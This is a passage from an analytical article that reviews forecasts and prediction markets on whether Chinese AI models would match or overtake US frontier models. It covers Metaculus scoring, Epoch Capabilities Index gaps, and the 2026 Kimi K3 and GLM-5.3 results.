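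The question also had a weight of 50%. Wilson and Bash explain that the tournament gave reduced weight to some questions whose outcomes were likely to be correlated, and a pair about the same Chinese models and leaderboard fits that description. The human contests that quarter worked differently, giving a panel of ten professional forecasters two days for each question and participants in the Quarterly Cup, an open contest, three to seven. The companion question drew 83 comments from its 32 forecasters, which would be a lot for people but is normal for programs that post their reasoning.

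The June 2025 question on whether OpenAI would be ranked first had the same one-day format, with bots included and a weight of 80%, according to Metaculus. Its 83 forecasters were probably mostly bots too.

This affects how much weight the 26.1% deserves. Over 96 shared questions, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 17.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 28.3), on a measure that works like a peer score between two teams. On yes-or-no questions alone the gap was 9.8 points, which means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 9% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. The bots were worse forecasters than the professionals, but their forecasts on yes-or-no questions still had some value.

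Metaculus instructed its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The bots still gave a fairly generous 26% chance that a Chinese model would outscore every OpenAI model within 19 days. RAND's crowd had given 30% to a top-three place at any time in a year. The difference between the two forecasts is not clear evidence of an effect from R1, because the forecasters and tests also differed. No bot forecasts from before R1 on a similar question are known.

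### How far ahead forecasters expected the US to be in 2027

By the summer of 2025, Metaculus had moved from whether a Chinese model would overtake a particular US lab to how long the US lead would be. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world will the* (2025) opened on 11 June 2025 and is about the position on 1 January 2027. Later that month Metaculus had only 11 forecasters on it. By October there were 101, and their forecasts were:

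| Measure | Expected US lead |
|---|---|
| RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks | 2.39 months |
| FrontierMath | 2.93 months |
| A "top capabilities benchmark" | 3.05 months |

The question compares the US with the rest of the world, so it covers French or British labs as well as Chinese ones. The expected US lead over China alone is therefore at least as long as these numbers, though the difference may be small because China was the main competitor. The question closes at the end of February 2027 and is due to resolve that June.

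These leads are far shorter than the 11.6 months that Metaculus forecasters gave in the question on training compute that closed in January 2025. The older figure came from 14 people and was about when a Chinese developer would reach a given amount of computing, while the newer ones are about test results, so the difference does not show that DeepSeek lowered expectations by eight or nine months. In early 2025, someone could have expected Chinese labs to trail by a year in computing power and by a few months in performance. V3 was a good reason to expect both, since it used a small fraction of GPT-4's training compute and its results were near those of newer US models.

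## How the forecasts turned out

Metaculus's community prediction was on the right side of 50% for both threshold questions and for the March 2025 question about OpenAI. RAND's crowd gave a Chinese model only a 30% chance of a top-three place, but R1 reached third. The scores are easy to misread, mainly because a correct forecast earns few Metaculus points when the question ends early.

### Correct forecasts with small scores

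The community prediction gave an 81% chance that a frontier Chinese model would exist before 2027, and the question resolved Yes. Over the full planned lifetime, a forecast of 81% would have earned

100 × (1 + log₂ 0.81) ≈ 69.6 points

but Metaculus lists a community baseline score of 2.0. The question opened on 11 January 2024 with a closing date 1,085 days later, and it resolved after 35 days. The other 1,050 days count as zero, which leaves 69.6 × 35 / 1,085, or about 2.2 points. The last 0.2 probably reflects lower forecasts early on, since a steady 77% would have earned 2.0. Nobody could have done much better: a forecaster who chose 99.9% in the first minute would have ended with 3.2 points.

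The question by dschwarz and will_aldred on a Chinese frontier lab lasted longer. An 83% forecast would have scored 73.1 points over the planned 946 days, but the question ran for only 364, which reduces that score to 28.1. The community scored 25.5 out of a possible 38 or so, equivalent to a steady forecast of about 79%.

According to Metaculus, the median baseline score across all yes-or-no forecasts on the site was 17 in November 2023. The two predictions were both correct and almost equally confident, but one scored above that median and the other far below it. Without the zeros for unused days, a forecaster could game a question with a deadline by starting near 100%, collecting a high score if the event came quickly, and lowering the forecast later if it did not.

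The peer scores, which compare the community prediction with individual forecasters, were 0.5 and 5.1. Adjusted for the questions ending early, they were about 15 and 13, so on both questions the community prediction's probability of Yes was roughly 15% higher, in relative terms, than a typical participant's.

Forecasters did less well on the related question of when a Chinese lab would train a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Their final median was only five weeks off, but Metaculus records a baseline score of 1.0. Even after correcting for the question ending early, the score is under 3, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range of dates. Either the good forecasts came late or the early ones were far off.

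### RAND's 30% and first place on the Arena

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's final crowd forecast was 30% when R1 ranked third, which gives a Brier score of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The late-November forecast of 24% would have scored 0.58, and always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. Metaculus's community averaged 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI, according to *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*.

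A single miss of this size does not show poor calibration. If a well-calibrated crowd gives 30% on ten questions, about three of the events should happen. The forecasts for those three each score 0.49 and the other seven each score 0.09, for an average of 0.21. It takes many 30% forecasts to show that a crowd is setting them too low. Even with twenty forecasts from a well-calibrated crowd, six of the events would happen on average, and four or eight would not be unusual.

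A single outcome is still some evidence that the crowd's forecast was too low. A forecaster who had said 60% gave the event twice the crowd's 30%, so the Yes resolution doubles the odds in favour of that forecaster's view over the crowd's. The timing strengthens the case a little, because R1 reached third place 108 days after the question opened. If the chance was spread evenly over a year, 30% for the year means only about 10% for the first 108 days. That assumption is rough, because model releases come in bursts.

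Forecasters were more accurate about whether a Chinese model would take first place. As of mid-2026, no Chinese model had reached number one on the Arena's overall leaderboard, according to State of AI. In April 2025, Manifold's traders gave all companies outside the five large US developers a combined 10% chance of being first at the end of that year. The Brier score of that forecast for the Chinese companies in the group is at most 0.01.

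### The March 2025 questions and FrontierMath

Both March 2025 questions resolved No. At the end of the quarter, no Chinese model had a higher Arena Score than every OpenAI model, and Metaculus records the same outcome for xAI's models.

On the OpenAI question, the displayed forecast of 26.1% gave No a 73.9% chance, which is worth 56.4 points, but Metaculus lists a score of 49.9. Under the scoring rules, there are two possible reasons for the gap, neither confirmed. The first is that time before the first forecast counts as zero. Questions in the bot tournament stayed open for an hour or less, and if this one was open for an hour and the first bot answered after seven minutes, a constant 26.1% would produce 49.9. The second is that the prediction may have changed while the question was open, since a steady 29.3% would give the same score.

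The two questions were so closely related that their results provide little more evidence than one result would. Nineteen days was also a short time for a lab to release a better model and collect enough votes.

It is unclear how Manifold's FrontierMath market resolved. Its last known price was 15%, in mid-December 2025. The rules required a No if a high enough score became widely known only after the end of the year, so a No was likely. If it did resolve No, the largest apparent reaction to R1 in any of these forecasts was in the wrong direction. The offers to buy Yes rose from 46% before R1's release to 55% and 60% after it, which would have worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 and 0.36.

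### How far behind Chinese models were

Few of these questions have resolved, so measurements of the gap itself are a useful check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes them with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models on a single scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, every model has a capability, and every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

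predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known results.

Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last time the best US model scored no higher on the index. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to late 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier of the index in that period was American. The 14-month gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. By December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

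Small revisions to the data can move the measured gap by months, because they can determine whether a Chinese model ties with o3 or falls just short. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points behind o3 in the December 2025 data, but only 0.8 points behind in Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, a difference that counts as a tie.

The lag appears shorter in the same 2026 data. From January, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the countries. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the US frontier clearly past that level, to 153.5, on 18 November 2025.

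Metaculus forecasters probably underestimated how far Chinese developers lagged in training compute. They expected a Chinese developer to reach 10²⁶ FLOP about 11.6 months after a Western one. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast implied a Chinese model above the threshold by about February 2026. Epoch's rough estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a very large Chinese model from September 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold. This evidence is not conclusive because many models have no compute estimate.

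### Kimi K3 and the bets on first place

In the spring of 2026, Polymarket traders saw little chance of a Chinese model taking first place in the Arena. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* stood at 2% in mid-May. A second market covered any time up to 31 December 2026. In mid-June, Yes cost about 6 to 8 cents on the dollar in that market, according to trades listed on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket.

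The two markets were fairly consistent. A 2% chance every six weeks adds up to about 9% between mid-June and the end of December. The December market also had a stricter rule, since a tie for first place counted only in the June market. By mid-June, the December market had only 195 traders and $25,000 in trades, so its price could move easily.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date, and it did very well on some tests. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) covered its first Arena results, and scaling01 collected others the day after the announcement. It was compared with three US models: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

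| Test | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Arena, overall text | Not first; tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the standard Opus 4.8 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Moonshot's own choice of 35 benchmarks | Beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 |
| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model |

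First place in front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website or app, did not settle the Polymarket question about overall text. As scaling01 points out, Moonshot's own list had no serious mathematics, long-document or cybersecurity tests. Of its 35 benchmarks, 24 were about images or working as an agent.

The size of the gap depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier by scaling01's calculation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 was strong. The Epoch figure includes FrontierMath, where K3 was weak, and accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. It is probably the better guide to general capability, but scaling01 computed K3's score from only a handful of early results. The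 score's 90% interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2, so the gap could be a couple of months larger or smaller.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* makes a stronger claim than the Epoch figure supports. Axios reported that earlier estimates had put China six to 12 months behind, and that in April the US government's AI testing centre had judged DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. A gap of about five months is smaller than most of those estimates, but K3 had erased the lead only in particular areas.

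People also disagreed about how Moonshot had got so close. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of distillation, meaning training their models on millions of exchanges with US models. A lab that depended on distillation would find it hard to take the lead, because it would need a stronger model to learn from. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 was the first real sign that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". Either distillation or skill at developing models could explain third place on a broad index.

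No dated price for the December market is known from after K3's release, so its effect on traders' expectations is unknown.

### The three-month lead expected for January 2027

By June 2026, before K3, Metaculus forecasters expected the US to have a shorter lead over the rest of the world on 1 January 2027 than they had earlier forecast. The newer figures are in the list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in*.

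| Measure | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 2.39 months | 1.97 months |
| FrontierMath | 2.93 months | 2.31 months |
| "Top capabilities benchmark" | 3.05 months | 1.85 months |

These forecasts are well below Epoch AI's seven-month average, but the two are not directly comparable. The average covers the period since 2023, including the long wait for a Chinese model better than GPT-4, while the forecasts are for a single day in 2027. The four or five months measured in 2026 is a fairer comparison. The forecasts also include every country outside the US, and they are about particular tests, on which the lead can be much shorter or longer than on a broad index.

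"Months ahead" can also mean two things. Epoch AI looks backward, at how long ago the US had what China has now. One can also look forward and estimate how long China will need to match the newest US model. scaling01 puts K3 about five months behind by the first definition. By the second, if trends continue, Chinese models as a group would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The two fastest Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, would match it in late December 2026, after almost nine months. The forward-looking gap is longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step, and it is less certain because it depends on extrapolation.

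Even so, the forecast of a 2.3-month lead on FrontierMath in January looks too low. K3, the strongest Chinese model in July 2026, had not caught up on that benchmark with a US model from the previous December, so the gap was at least seven months. For the forecast to be right, K3's successors or another country's models would have to catch up very quickly. A lead of about two months is much more plausible on coding and agent tasks.

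### Chinese models in late 2026

In late September 2026, Willison quoted an Anthropic report on GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai. On 100 difficult tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, never succeeded. The report came less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, whereas scaling01's trend projected that Z.ai would match that model's overall capability at the end of December. The gap in this dangerous skill was small, but a single benchmark with few successes does not show that the trend was too slow.

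The overall order had not changed by the end of November. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) calls the frontier "largely a contest among just three companies", Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Dozens of Chinese developers with competitive models were behind them. Gul doubts that any single Chinese company will ever beat the US labs on every measure and expects different companies to lead in different areas, as ByteDance has done with its video generator Seedance. If Gul is right, questions about a Chinese model ranking first overall could keep resolving No while Chinese models win on more and more individual tests.

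One of Gul's examples is relevant to the Metaculus question about Chinese chips, to which forecasters had assigned a 71% probability by October 2024. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, LongCat was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Its heavy use shows that a Chinese company could train a competitive model without Nvidia chips, as most of those forecasters had expected, though it doesn't make LongCat a frontier model under Metaculus's rules.
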